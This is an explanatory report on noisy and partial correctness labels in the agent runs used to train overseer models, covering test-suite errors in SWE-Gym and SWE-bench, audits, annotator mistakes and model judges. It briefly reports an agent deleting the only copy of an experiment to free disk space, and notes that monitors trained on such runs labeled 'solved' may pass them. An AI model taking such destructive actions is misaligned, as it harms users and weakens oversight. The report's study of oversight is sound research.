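# Noisy and partial correctness labels in the agent trajectories used to train overseers

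## Overseers, agent trajectories and correctness labels

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly issuing commands and reading the results until it ends the run. Developers want to know which runs came out right, but people can read only a few because the runs are long and numerous, so developers train a second model to judge them. Research papers call this second model a reward model, a verifier or a critic. This report uses *overseer* for all three, meaning a model trained to score an agent's run, or one step of a run, for correctness.

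An overseer learns from recorded agent runs labeled "correct" or "wrong". The labels come from software tests, people, other models, or records of what users did with the work, and all of these sources produce errors. Some errors average out over thousands of examples, but others follow a pattern that the overseer learns. Most of the difficulty is in telling these two kinds of error apart.

### One run and its label

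Moto is a Python library that imitates Amazon's cloud services so that programmers can test their code without using those services. A user reported that moto raised no error when a program removed a permission that did not exist, whereas Amazon's service raises a ResourceNotFoundException. This report is now one of 2,438 tasks in SWE-Gym, a training collection that Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) built from real GitHub issues and described in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*.

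The agent receives the text of the report and a copy of the code. It might search for the function that removes permissions, read it, add a check that raises the exception, run the changed code and submit the fix. Software then runs tests that the agent has never seen, which come from the change that originally fixed the problem. The run gets the label "success" if every test passes and "failure" otherwise.

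Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* that one hidden test in this case also requires the error message to read "No policy is associated with the given resource." The report never gives that wording, so an agent that raises the right exception with a different message fails. The model they tested failed all eight attempts, but passed seven of eight after they added the required message to the task description. The test can label a correct run "wrong", which is called a *false negative*.

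The opposite error is a *false positive*, a wrong run with the label "correct". In a task from the data library pandas, one patch passed every hidden test although it ignored an argument called "into", which no test happened to exercise. (Some papers on error detection swap the two terms, because for them the "positive" finding is a mistake.)

### Trajectories, outcome labels and step labels

A *trajectory*, also called a run or an episode, is the full record of an attempt. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) write it as a sequence of steps, τ = (s₁, …, s_T), where each step holds a thought, an action and the observation the environment returned. In the moto run, one step would be the thought "the check is missing here", the edit to the file, and the editor's confirmation. The paper's runs average 28 steps on software tasks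 and 33 on terminal tasks, and the longest reach 200.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an overseer as a function of the goal and the trajectory. The goal is needed because the same clicks that correctly complete one request can be a mistake under another. The output can be a yes or no, a score between 0 and 1, or a score for every step.

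The labels differ in the same way. An *outcome label* records whether the whole run succeeded, while a *step label* applies to a single step. Outcome labels are much easier to produce, since a test suite can generate thousands of them, but a single outcome label on a 200-step run doesn't show where the run went wrong.

### Four things that "correct" may record

Even a label that contains no error can mean several things, and papers are not always explicit about which one they have in mind.

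A "correct" label most often means that the agent achieved the goal. Rosset and colleagues ask whether a reasonable user, looking at the end state, would consider the task done. In their view, such a user would accept $5.95 rounded to $6, but not an unrequested warranty bought along with the product. Hidden tests are an automated substitute for this judgement.

A label may instead record that each step was sound. Suppose an agent finds the right product in a web shop but then reaches a login page and has no password. Rosset and colleagues give that run full marks for execution and a failure for outcome. A run can also be labelled a success despite an unsound step, which is more worrying. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find. The run counted as solved, even though that directory had held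 the only copy of a long-running experiment.

Rahman and colleagues count a step as an error if it changes the state, was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time, and leads away from any path that could still solve the task. By this standard, 30.5% of the runs that contained an error still solved the task, because something later made up for it.

A step label may also record that success was still reachable after the step, which is a weaker claim than that the step was sound. *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses this meaning, deriving step labels by letting an agent continue several times from an intermediate point and averaging the outcomes. The average depends on both the step and the agent that continues from it. A strong agent can recover from mistakes that a weak one cannot, so the same mistake may get a much higher value when a strong agent continues from it. A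 sensible first step on a hopeless task gets a value near zero.

Finally, "correct" may mean that a user accepted the work. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses two such signals from a coding agent in everyday use. One is whether the project merged the pull request, a bundle of changes that the agent contributed to. The other is code survival, the share of the agent's lines still present in the final merged version. Both are *outcome proxies*, observable events used in place of correctness. They are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because several conversations may feed one pull request and users sometimes undo the agent's changes or push their own fixes before merging.

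These can diverge widely, as they did in the moto run. The agent raised the right exception with its own message. Its steps were sound and it achieved the goal as the report stated it. A maintainer might well have accepted the change, but the change failed the hidden tests.

### How developers train an overseer

The verifier that Pan and colleagues trained on SWE-Gym, which they first posted in December 2024, is a good historical example because its recipe is simple and later work kept it nearly intact.

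They reused runs they had already sampled to train the agent itself. One batch came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and contained 443 successes, as judged by the hidden tests. The other came from their own agent, a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and contained 875. To these 1,318 successful runs they added 1,318 failed ones, drawn at random from the same two batches in matching numbers. They turned each run into a training text made up of the interaction log, a question asking whether the assistant had resolved the user's request, and the answer, YES for a success and NO for a failure. They then fine-tuned a Qwen coding model to produce the answer.

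When the finished overseer judges a new run, nobody needs it to write the answer out. The program reads off the probability the model gives to YES and the probability it gives to NO as the next word, and computes

r = p(YES) / (p(YES) + p(NO)).

If the model puts 0.6 on YES and 0.2 on NO, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.75.

The instructions tell the overseer to judge whether a run satisfies the request, including "all edge cases and requirements specified", but the answers in the training data come from the tests. Where the two disagree, training pushes the overseer towards the tests. For example, a moto run that raises the right exception with the wrong wording in its message is labelled NO.

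Pan and colleagues then tested the overseer on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 GitHub issues that people had screened for quality. Their agent solved 20.6% of the tasks with a single run. When the overseer chose among eight runs per task, the agent solved 29.8%, and with sixteen runs it solved 32.0%. At least one of the sixteen runs succeeded in 42.8% of the tasks, so a perfect overseer would have scored about eleven points higher. These solve rates are very low by present standards, but the method has remained useful. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) used the same YES/NO format with up to 100,000 training examples, and selection among 32 runs raised a much stronger agent from 67.0% to 74.6%.

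### What overseers are for

These experiments use *best-of-N selection*, which chooses the highest-scored of N runs. A variant that needs fewer runs samples them one at a time and stops at the first whose score passes a threshold. With this rule, Wang and colleagues needed only 1.35 attempts per task on average, compared with eight for the full procedure. Xia and colleagues also apply scores during a run, keeping only the most promising partial runs at each step.

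Overseers also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which shifts the agent's parameters towards whatever scores well, and they filter training data. Wang and colleagues used their critic to select recorded interactions for fine-tuning a coding agent, which then solved 47.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 46.2% after training on a random selection of the same size. The difference is eight tasks out of 500, so the result warrants some caution.

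The remaining use is monitoring. Rahman and colleagues list safety auditing among the purposes of a model that can locate mistakes, and the deleted experiment shows why this is useful. With an inaccurate score, best-of-N selection loses one candidate out of several. Errors matter more in monitoring, because a monitor trained on destructive runs labeled "solved" may pass similar runs, which it was meant to catch.

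### Measuring an overseer: AUC and calibration

Two measures recur throughout the literature. *AUC* is the chance that the overseer scores a randomly chosen correct run above a randomly chosen wrong one. An overseer that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. *Calibration* is how closely the overseer's scores match the share of runs that are correct. If an overseer is well calibrated, about 80% of the runs it scores at 0.8 are correct.

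AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score leaves the AUC and every best-of-N choice unchanged, but a run that scored 0.9 now scores 0.45, which ruins the calibration. Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves, so poor calibration can harm training. Shum and colleagues compared two overseers that were nearly equal at selection, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 points, but their AUCs differed by 0.095 and one was about three times better calibrated. Training improved steadily when the better-calibrated one supplied the reward, but became unstable and collapsed with the other.

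The ratio of successful to failed runs in the training set affects calibration in particular. When Shum and colleagues changed it from 2:1 to 1:8, the AUC on one agent's runs fell only from 0.805 to 0.778, but the average gap between scores and actual frequencies rose from 0.080 to 0.349.

A good AUC does not guarantee good selection either, because researchers usually compute it over runs from many tasks at once. An overseer that had only learned to recognise easy tasks would get an AUC above 0.5, since runs on easy tasks succeed more often, but it would not help choose between eight runs on the same task. Wang and colleagues report a critic with an AUC of 0.59 on SWE-bench runs. On tasks with mixed results, its best-of-eight choices succeeded 45.6% of the time, compared with 57.9% for random choice. Task difficulty is one possible explanation for the mismatch between AUC and selection.

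### Wrong labels, missing labels and labels of the wrong thing

Researchers tend to say "noisy labels" for three defects that call for different remedies.

A *wrong label* is an incorrect answer to the question the label was meant to answer. The moto and pandas cases are examples. Someone who looks closely enough can correct a wrong label, and if these errors are random, training can partly compensate for them even if no one knows which labels are wrong.

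A *missing label* is one that is absent from the data. Wang and colleagues divided their users' conversations into 151,837 segments, each running from a request to the point where the agent said it was finished. About 6% of the segments had a label for merging, and 4% had one for code survival. The labels are not missing at random, since a segment gets a survival label only if someone can trace a code change back to it.

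An *accurate label of the wrong thing* is the hardest labelling problem to notice, because checking the label turns up no mistake. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 changes written by AI agents. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of those that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. They rejected some because the code did not work or broke something else, so the passing label was a false positive. They rejected others for style and for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests do not measure, so the label was still accurate about what the tests covered. Maintainers' reviews are not fully reliable either. They approved only 68% of the original human fixes when METR resubmitted them, although the projects had merged every one. The estimate of one half already allows for this.

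An overseer trained to predict whether code passes tests can fail to predict how the code fares in real use. Wang and colleagues trained critics only on runs with test labels, then used them to predict real-use outcomes. The AUC was 0.48 for merging and 0.45 for code survival, where chance is 0.5. Cleaner test labels would hardly have helped, because they would still only measure whether the code passed the tests.

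### A worked example: 1,000 runs

Take 1,000 runs, of which 500 are truly correct. Let *a* be the share of wrong runs that carry the label "correct", and *b* the share of correct runs that carry the label "wrong". With a = 0.10 and b = 0.20, the data look like this:

| | Label "correct" | Label "wrong" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Truly wrong | 50 | 450 | 500 |
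| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

Someone who sees only the labels counts 450 successes and 550 failures, but 50 of those successes are wrong runs and 100 of those failures are correct runs. The signal left in the labels is J = 1 − a − b = 0.70, the difference between how often a correct run is labeled "correct" (80%) and how often a wrong run is (10%). With perfect labels, J is 1. At J = 0, both kinds of run are labeled "correct" equally often, so the labels carry no information about correctness. When J is negative, wrong runs are labeled "correct" more often than correct runs are.

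The rates a and b are shares of the truly wrong and the truly correct runs, so one cannot read them off the labelled groups. Here 50 of the 450 apparent successes are false, or 11%, which happens to be close to a. On harder tasks the two figures differ more. If only 50 of the 1,000 runs were truly correct, the same a and b would give 40 genuine successes and 95 false ones, so about 70% of the apparent successes would be wrong. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues report that about a quarter of the passing patches in their audit of SWE-Gym were wrong, which is a share of the passes and not an estimate of a.

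The table also doesn't show which tasks the errors come from. The 100 false negatives might be spread over all kinds of task, or nearly all of them might come from tasks like the one in moto, where a test requires a particular sentence. The counts, a, b and J are the same in both cases, but only in the second could an overseer learn from the errors that a correct fix with an unexpected error message counts as a failure.

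## Errors in labels that come from software tests

Most outcome labels for coding agents come from tests that programmers wrote for another purpose. Several research groups have checked these tests, and their results show how often the labels are wrong and on which tasks.

### Where the tests come from

As in the moto task, the hidden tests in other tasks mined from code repositories come from the pull request that resolved the issue. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of these tests. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after the fix and catch changes that break something else.

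Before accepting a task, the builders run the tests on the old code and the original human fix, called the reference fix or gold patch. Pan and colleagues kept a task for SWE-Gym if the reference fix passed more tests than the old code. Setting up the software for this check took them about 200 hours of manual work.

The labels are right for every possible run only if the tests pass every patch that resolves the issue and fail every patch that doesn't. The builders' check confirms this only for the reference fix, which passes, and the unchanged code, which fails. Correct patches that fail the tests become false negatives, and wrong patches that pass become false positives.

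Tests written alongside a fix may reject correct patches, because the developer knows the fix's function names and messages and may write tests that depend on them. The tests may also accept wrong patches, since the developer wants to confirm that this fix works and has no reason to guard against wrong patches that nobody has written yet. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* adds that issues and pull requests often grow out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so the issue text may omit things that the tests check.

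### Tests that reject correct fixes

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues published an audit of SWE-Gym that examined each assertion in the fail-to-pass tests. An assertion is a single check, for example that a function returns a certain value or raises a certain exception. Two models from different companies, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, rated every assertion. Both models received the issue, the tests, the reference fix and the relevant code, but not how often any agent had solved the task. They flagged an assertion if passing it might require information that neither the issue nor the repository provides. This criterion covers an assertion that depends on a private function name found only in the reference fix, but not one that depends on a naming convention visible in nearby code.

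To check a flag, a coding agent wrote a *witness*, an alternative fix that follows the issue but differs from the reference fix in the flagged detail, and ran the hidden tests on it. The task received a verdict of "rejects correct fixes" only if the tests rejected the witness and the model that wrote it considered it a reasonable reading of the issue. On 374 tasks, mostly ones where the two models disagreed or were unsure, each model also reviewed the other's witness and the two debated. This review and debate cleared 171 of these tasks.

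Of the 2,001 tasks judged in this way, 1,091 (55%) have a test that rejects correct fixes. Both models upheld 963 of these verdicts, and only one model upheld the other 128. About half of the verdicts involve behaviour that was never requested in the issue. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appear in about a fifth of them, and a task can have more than one of these problems.

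Running a witness shows whether the tests reject a particular program, which guards against a model misreading the test, but it doesn't show whether that program is correct. Nearly all the witnesses (98.3%) pass every pass-to-pass test, and 92.1% also pass every fail-to-pass test that contains no flagged assertion, so most of them fail only on the disputed detail. Deciding whether the agent should have known that detail still takes judgement. For example, two models disagreed about a task from MONAI, a medical imaging library, in a way that more testing would not resolve. The issue reports that a function adds a dimension to certain arrays, and it illustrates the underlying cause with a plain integer. The hidden test also calls the function on an integer. One model judged that the issue was only about arrays, while the other judged that the issue had named the cause, so a fix that left integers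 wrong had not resolved it.

Two of the paper's authors therefore labelled 105 items by hand, without AI assistance and without seeing the verdicts. Both agreed that the information was missing for 33 of 45 flagged assertions. Among 30 assertions from tasks that had survived the audit, one author found missing information in three and the other in one. The human labels supported the flags on all eight assertions from tasks that a small model never solved, but on only 25 of 37 from tasks it sometimes solved, so some of the verdicts on easier tasks are probably wrong. The audit seems to have missed few cases among the tasks it cleared. When 79 of these tasks, chosen at random, went through the full procedure, two received a verdict.

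The errors are much more common in tasks that look hard. Zhang and colleagues drew a training sample of 512 original tasks, each of which the small model, Qwen3.5-9B, had attempted eight times. The audit found tests that reject correct fixes in 74% of the tasks that the model never solved and 20% of those it sometimes solved. Including tasks that the team could repair raises these figures to 83% and 28%. The gap remains when counting only verdicts that both models upheld (68% and 13%) and when using labels that human annotators had produced for an earlier study (61% and 21%).

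The most direct evidence comes from repairing the tasks. The team added the missing requirement to the issue text of 184 tasks and left nearly all the tests as they were. On the repaired tasks where they could compare results, the model succeeded an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts. Its results did not change on the unrepaired tasks that they measured again. Many of the repaired tasks had looked hard only because correct solutions were failing the tests.

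OpenAI had found similar problems in SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. One task for the code checker pylint is to improve diagrams, but the tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description left out. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

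OpenAI chose these tasks because models failed them, so the 59.4% does not apply to all 500 tasks in the benchmark, but the flawed tasks OpenAI found still make up about 16% of the benchmark. Three experts had independently reviewed each task before the benchmark's release in 2024 to remove such problems.

People wrote explicit requirements for each SWE-bench Pro task to make the benchmark better, but OpenAI estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. It withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark. An automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents supervised by researchers then judged 200 of them broken, while a review with five engineers per task identified 249. Neither review covered tasks that the filter didn't flag, so more may be broken.

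*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. For 247 of the 480, the main change was to the grading software or its environment, so the total is not an estimate of how many tasks had unfair tests. One such defect made the test program start up to 128 parallel processes on small test files and crash with the message "no tests ran". Another 141 tasks had tests that required something the instructions never stated. The engineers also rejected the flags on 45 tasks, most often because an automated audit had wrongly claimed that the instructions gave away the solution.

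The team checked its repairs with something like a witness, except that a person wrote the solution instead of a model. An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix worked from the revised instructions alone, and the team released the revision only if the engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. This is stronger evidence than a reviewer's opinion that the text looks clear, although other correct solutions remain untested.

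### A test that requires the exact warning text

The effect of an unfair test on labels is easiest to see in a task that an agent sometimes solves. In one pandas task from SWE-Gym, the issue asks the developers to discourage users from passing raw JSON text to `read_json` and to have them wrap the text in a `StringIO` object instead. The issue does not say how to word the warning, but the hidden test requires the original developers' warning word for word, including the sentence "To read from a literal string, wrap it in a 'StringIO' object."

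Qwen3.5-9B passed in two of its eight initial attempts. Zhang and colleagues then followed the task through reinforcement learning with GRPO, which samples several runs of the same task and scores each against the group's average reward. In one group of eight, every run added a warning. Two used the original sentence and passed, while four failed only the wording test. The average reward was 2/8 = 0.25, so the two passing runs each received an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the other six each received −0.25. Training therefore made the original wording more likely and the four runs that failed only on wording less likely.

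In six such groups across two training runs, 8 attempts earned the reward and 15 others failed only this test. When the researchers removed the wording check, 11 of those 15 passed.

The model could guess the sentence possibly because it had seen pandas' public code during training. OpenAI reports a clear case of a model relying on such memory, with GPT-5.2 on a task from the web framework Django. The tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. A pass on such a task may reflect the model's memory more than its programming ability.

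### Wrong patches that pass

To find incorrect patches that pass the tests, Zhang and colleagues collected 1,854 distinct patches written by Qwen3.5-9B that had passed on audited tasks. The two auditing models judged each patch without seeing the tests or the reference fix. A patch counted as a false positive only if both models judged it wrong and a *counterexample* confirmed it. A counterexample is a short script whose output is the same on the old code and the reference fix but different on the patch. It shows that the patch changed behaviour that the reference fix did not.

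By this rule, 484 of the passing patches (26.1%) were wrong. Another 37.3% remained undecided, including 172 that both models classified as wrong without a working counterexample. The rule also misses incomplete fixes, because it only detects changes to the old code's existing behaviour. But a change in behaviour is not always a mistake. The two human annotators reviewed 15 of the confirmed cases; one judged 10 wrong and the other judged 12 wrong.

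Unlike false negatives, false positives do not concentrate on hard tasks. They made up 19% to 36% of passing patches at every level of difficulty, so difficulty is little help in finding them. More than half of the tasks with any passing patch had at least one false positive.

Earlier estimates for SWE-bench Verified are somewhat lower. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied passing patches from three agents. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When they ran all of the developers' tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had a model write tests to distinguish each patch from the reference fix, and 29.6% of patches behaved differently. Of 77 such patches that they inspected by hand, 28.6% were certainly wrong. They put the overall share of wrong patches at about 11%.

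In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a model turn the reference fix into plausible but faulty versions that still passed the original tests, then wrote new tests to reject them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents, or 19.8%, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one Django task, 25 patches sent a database password to another program without first converting it to text. The original test missed this error because it only used passwords that were already text.

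It is debatable whether the Django issue covers passwords that are numbers, and stricter tests can introduce false negatives. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by loosening any new test that was tied too closely to the reference fix, but the risk remains. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a case in which extended tests for short programming exercises rejected 15.3% of a model's solutions that the original tests had accepted. On inspection, only about half of the rejected solutions were wrong. The three estimates of 11%, 20% and 26% come from different agents and different standards of proof, so they don't show that one collection has worse tests than another.

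### What better labels changed in training

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether the errors matter for training an agent. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on four sets of 512 tasks, with three random seeds per set. The first set contained original tasks. In the second, they replaced the tasks that the model never solved with ones it sometimes solved, which is a common way to filter training data. The third contained audited tasks of the same difficulty as the first set, and the fourth contained the third set's tasks with new tests added against false positives. The table gives the average percentage of attempts that solved a task on two benchmarks not included in the training data.

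| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro V2 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 | 53.8 | |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 | +1.4 |
| Original, filtered by pass rate | 61.3 | 51.4 | +0.9 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 | +3.9 |
| Audited, with added tests | 62.6 | 57.3 | +4.5 |

Training on audited tasks beat training on the original ones by 2.4 points on the first benchmark and 2.7 on the second. Filtering by pass rate gave no such gain, even though it removes the tasks where false negatives are most common.

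This follows from how GRPO works. If all eight runs of a task fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. The 57 flawed tasks that the model never solved made up 11.1% of all groups but only 0.9% of the groups that affected training. The 85 flawed tasks that it sometimes solved, like the pandas task, made up 19.5% of the groups that affected training. A filter on pass rate removes the 57 and keeps the 85, so it discards 40% of the flawed tasks but only 4% of the flawed-task groups that affected training.

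The added tests had no detectable effect on the benchmark scores. They lowered the reward during training by about 13 points on the tasks that received them, almost entirely because the grading was stricter. In the two runs compared, the model trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points more often than a model trained without them would have.

This is weak evidence that false positives are harmless. The new tests covered only 143 of the 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the false positives. The benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so their scores could not show whether the model was writing fewer of those patches.

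Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, obtained a different result with a more thorough change. They started with 17,861 tasks that had passed the usual check against the reference fix. On 5,351 of them (30%), a plausible wrong patch written from the issue alone still earned the full reward. They strengthened the tests for most of these and trained a smaller model on 4,889 tasks, once with the old tests and once with the new. The model reached 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 training steps with the new tests, but no more than 55.5% in 350 steps with the old ones. The old tests were known to be too weak for every task in this experiment, which may be why the effect was visible. Most of their comparisons rely on a single training run, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

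The evidence from Zhang and colleagues has limits too. They used one model, one source of tasks and a short training period, and on each benchmark the weakest audited run scored below the best run on original tasks. The team also removed some tasks, repaired others and added replacements, so the audited set differed from the original in several ways at once. The result for the pass-rate filter is particularly sensitive to a single run, because without its worst run its average gain would be 2.3 points, more than the original tasks gave. The advantage of the audited tasks over the original ones is less sensitive to single runs, and stays at 1.4 points or more on each benchmark whichever run is left out.

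### What this implies for overseers

Several overseers learned from SWE-Gym's labels. Pan and colleagues trained their verifier entirely on them. All Hands AI, the company behind the OpenHands coding agent, used SWE-Gym runs to train a 2025 critic that spreads the final test result back over the earlier steps. Shum and colleagues trained SWE-RM on SWE-Gym and three other collections. Zhang and colleagues retrained agents, not overseers, so what follows is an inference from their audit.

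The false negatives that had no effect on the agent probably do affect an overseer. GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every run fails, but a verifier trained to answer YES or NO learns from each run separately, so a correct run labelled NO affects it even if every other run on that task has the same label. Tasks that an agent never passes supply only NO labels, and unfair tests are most common in these tasks. Filtering by pass rate could therefore help an overseer more than it helped the agent.

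Most failed runs on flawed tasks may still be genuine failures. In two of their training runs, Zhang and colleagues disabled the flagged checks wherever they could and retested the 3,613 failed attempts on flawed tasks, of which 706 now passed. The two runs contained about 9,800 failures in total, so at least 7% of all the NO labels depended on flagged checks alone. The true share is probably higher, because they could not disable nearly half of these checks. The share could be higher or lower for Pan and colleagues' verifier. Their agents were much weaker, so more of their failures were probably real. But Zhang and colleagues deliberately limited never-solved tasks to 15% of their sample, compared with 54% of the pool they drew from, which may have made their share lower.

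Pan and colleagues used 1,318 successful runs as YES examples. If 26% of those were wrong, as in the audit, the verifier learned from about 340 wrong runs labeled YES. Adding other collections, as Shum and colleagues did, would not necessarily help, because one of those they added, R2E-Gym, was among the three in which Liu and colleagues found many weak tests.

Good results on SWE-bench Verified can't rule out that an overseer has learned to prefer whatever flawed tests accept. The benchmark's tests contain the same kinds of error, so that preference could raise the overseer's score. Even better tests would not measure whether the work survives review, which is why OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) turns to data from real use.

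A direct experiment would be to train the same overseer once on the original labels and once on the audited labels, then compare the two versions on runs that people have judged. Part of the material already exists in the 484 confirmed false positives that Zhang and colleagues suggest using as a benchmark for verifiers. That benchmark would measure how often an overseer approves a patch that passed its tests but is known to be wrong.

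## Errors made by human and model annotators

Many agent tasks, such as hiring a cleaner or comparing car prices on a live website, have no software tests. Benchmark builders sometimes use fixed rules instead, comparing the agent's answer or the final page with a stored solution. Like hidden tests, these rules reject some correct runs. On AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs with expert labels, the rules pass only 55.9% of the runs that the experts called successful, according to figures in *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Rules also go out of date, for example when a company appoints a new chief executive and the stored answer still names the old one.

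Developers therefore ask people to label the runs, or use a *model judge*, a language model given a run and instructions for grading it. Both people and model judges can accept answers that a rule's writer would never anticipate. But they have to read the run to do this, and they make most of their errors while reading it.

### Why people mislabel long runs

The evidence that decides a label may be in a single screenshot. Rosset and colleagues describe an agent that had to look up how an image-captioning model performs. It opened the right abstract, which gives an improvement of 2.8% on the CIDEr measure, but reported 6.2%. Because the agent found the right page and gave a plausible number, an annotator will probably accept this run unless they check the figure against that screenshot.

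In another task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the filters correctly and sorted by price, but the results showed a cheaper car than the one it chose. The annotator admitted trusting the run at first because the method looked careful.

A confident final report makes this worse. One agent listed the services at several UPS collection points. No screenshot showed these services, but they sounded like normal UPS services, and the same annotator gave credit for them. The annotator later described this as filling gaps with "likely true" background knowledge.

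Wan and colleagues measured a related effect in a model judge. They took 123 runs in which a single screenshot is enough to determine the outcome, always gave the judge that screenshot, and then added others from the same run. The judge's *precision*, the share of accepted runs that are really correct, fell from 56% to 45%. Meaningless images of the same size did not cause a similar drop, so the cause was the competing content rather than the length of the input. They tested only one small model this way, and no people. Very long runs are also hard to submit to a model judge, because a request with hundreds of screenshots can reach 500 megabytes. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) reports that such requests went through only with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models.

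Other labels go wrong because the goal is ambiguous. A user who asks where the NeurIPS 2025 conference takes place may or may not need to be told about the secondary venue in Mexico City, and a user who asks for a table through Resy may or may not accept a booking through OpenTable. Rosset and colleagues tell annotators to judge by the user's main intent, so the OpenTable booking normally passes. Without such a rule, two careful annotators could both understand the run and still give it opposite labels.

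Blocked tasks are hard to label correctly because an agent can behave well without succeeding, as in the run that ended at a login page. An annotator who wants to reward an agent for honestly reporting the obstacle may well record a success, which is a false positive in the outcome label. An annotator could also wrongly record a failure when an agent stops before the final payment because it has no permission to pay. That agent has bought nothing, but it counts as successful under Rosset and colleagues' guidelines.

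### Cohen's kappa

Researchers usually check human labels by having two people label the same runs. The plain percentage of agreement can mislead, because two people who both answer "failure" nearly every time will agree often even if they never look at the runs. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each person kept their own rate of "success" answers but gave them out at random. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Here are two invented sets of 100 runs:

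| | Each annotator accepts 50 runs | Each annotator accepts 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "success" | 40 | 10 |
| Only the first says "success" | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second says "success" | 10 | 10 |
| Both say "failure" | 40 | 70 |
| Observed agreement, p_o | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement, p_e | 50% | 68% |
| κ | 0.60 | 0.38 |

In the right-hand column, the annotators would by chance both label a run "success" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases and "failure" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, for a total chance agreement of 68%. They agree on 80 runs in each column, but most of the agreement in the right-hand column would be expected by chance.

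κ measures agreement, which is not the same as accuracy. If the same false report takes in both annotators, they agree and κ goes up.

### The Universal Verifier

Rosset and colleagues built a model judge called the Universal Verifier for agents that operate web pages. It first writes a list of scoring criteria from the task alone, because an earlier version that wrote and scored the criteria in one step tended to invent criteria the agent had already met. It then rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant few for each. It scores the criteria once from the agent's text alone and once with the screenshots, to expose claims that the screenshots don't support. A further pass checks for side effects nobody asked for. The verifier outputs a process score between 0 and 1 and a separate yes-or-no judgment of the outcome. Judging a run with 47 screenshots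 took 65 calls to a language model.

To test it, they assembled CUAVerifierBench, which has human labels for both process and outcome. In-house experts labelled 140 runs. Annotators hired through the company Browserbase labelled another 106, with two people per run. For comparison, the team also ran two older judges. The WebVoyager judge reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer, while WebJudge reads a selection of screenshots and the list of actions. The table gives a (failed runs accepted), b (successful runs rejected) and the resulting J, with the human outcome labels taken as the truth.

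| Judge and base model | Internal: a | b | J | External: a | b | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.28 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.46 | 28% | 18% | 0.54 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.45 | 40% | 12% | 0.48 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.36 | 26% | 29% | 0.45 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.67 | 8% | 31% | 0.61 |

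Giving the older judges a stronger base model, GPT-5.2, sharply cut their false positives but raised their false negatives. WebJudge became worse overall, with J falling on both sets. The Universal Verifier uses the same model and does better, which suggests that its procedure accounts for much of the gain.

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that model judges lean towards accepting. In one study of mathematics answers, a judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. They also cite a model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, and the table shows that changing the base model can turn a lenient judge into a strict one.

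The paper's figures imply that only about one in six of the external runs succeeded, so more than a third of the runs the Universal Verifier accepted were failures by the human labels, even though its false-positive rate was only 8%. The internal result may also look better than it should, because the internal set was used for development and the designer used agreement with human labels to guide 32 rounds of changes.

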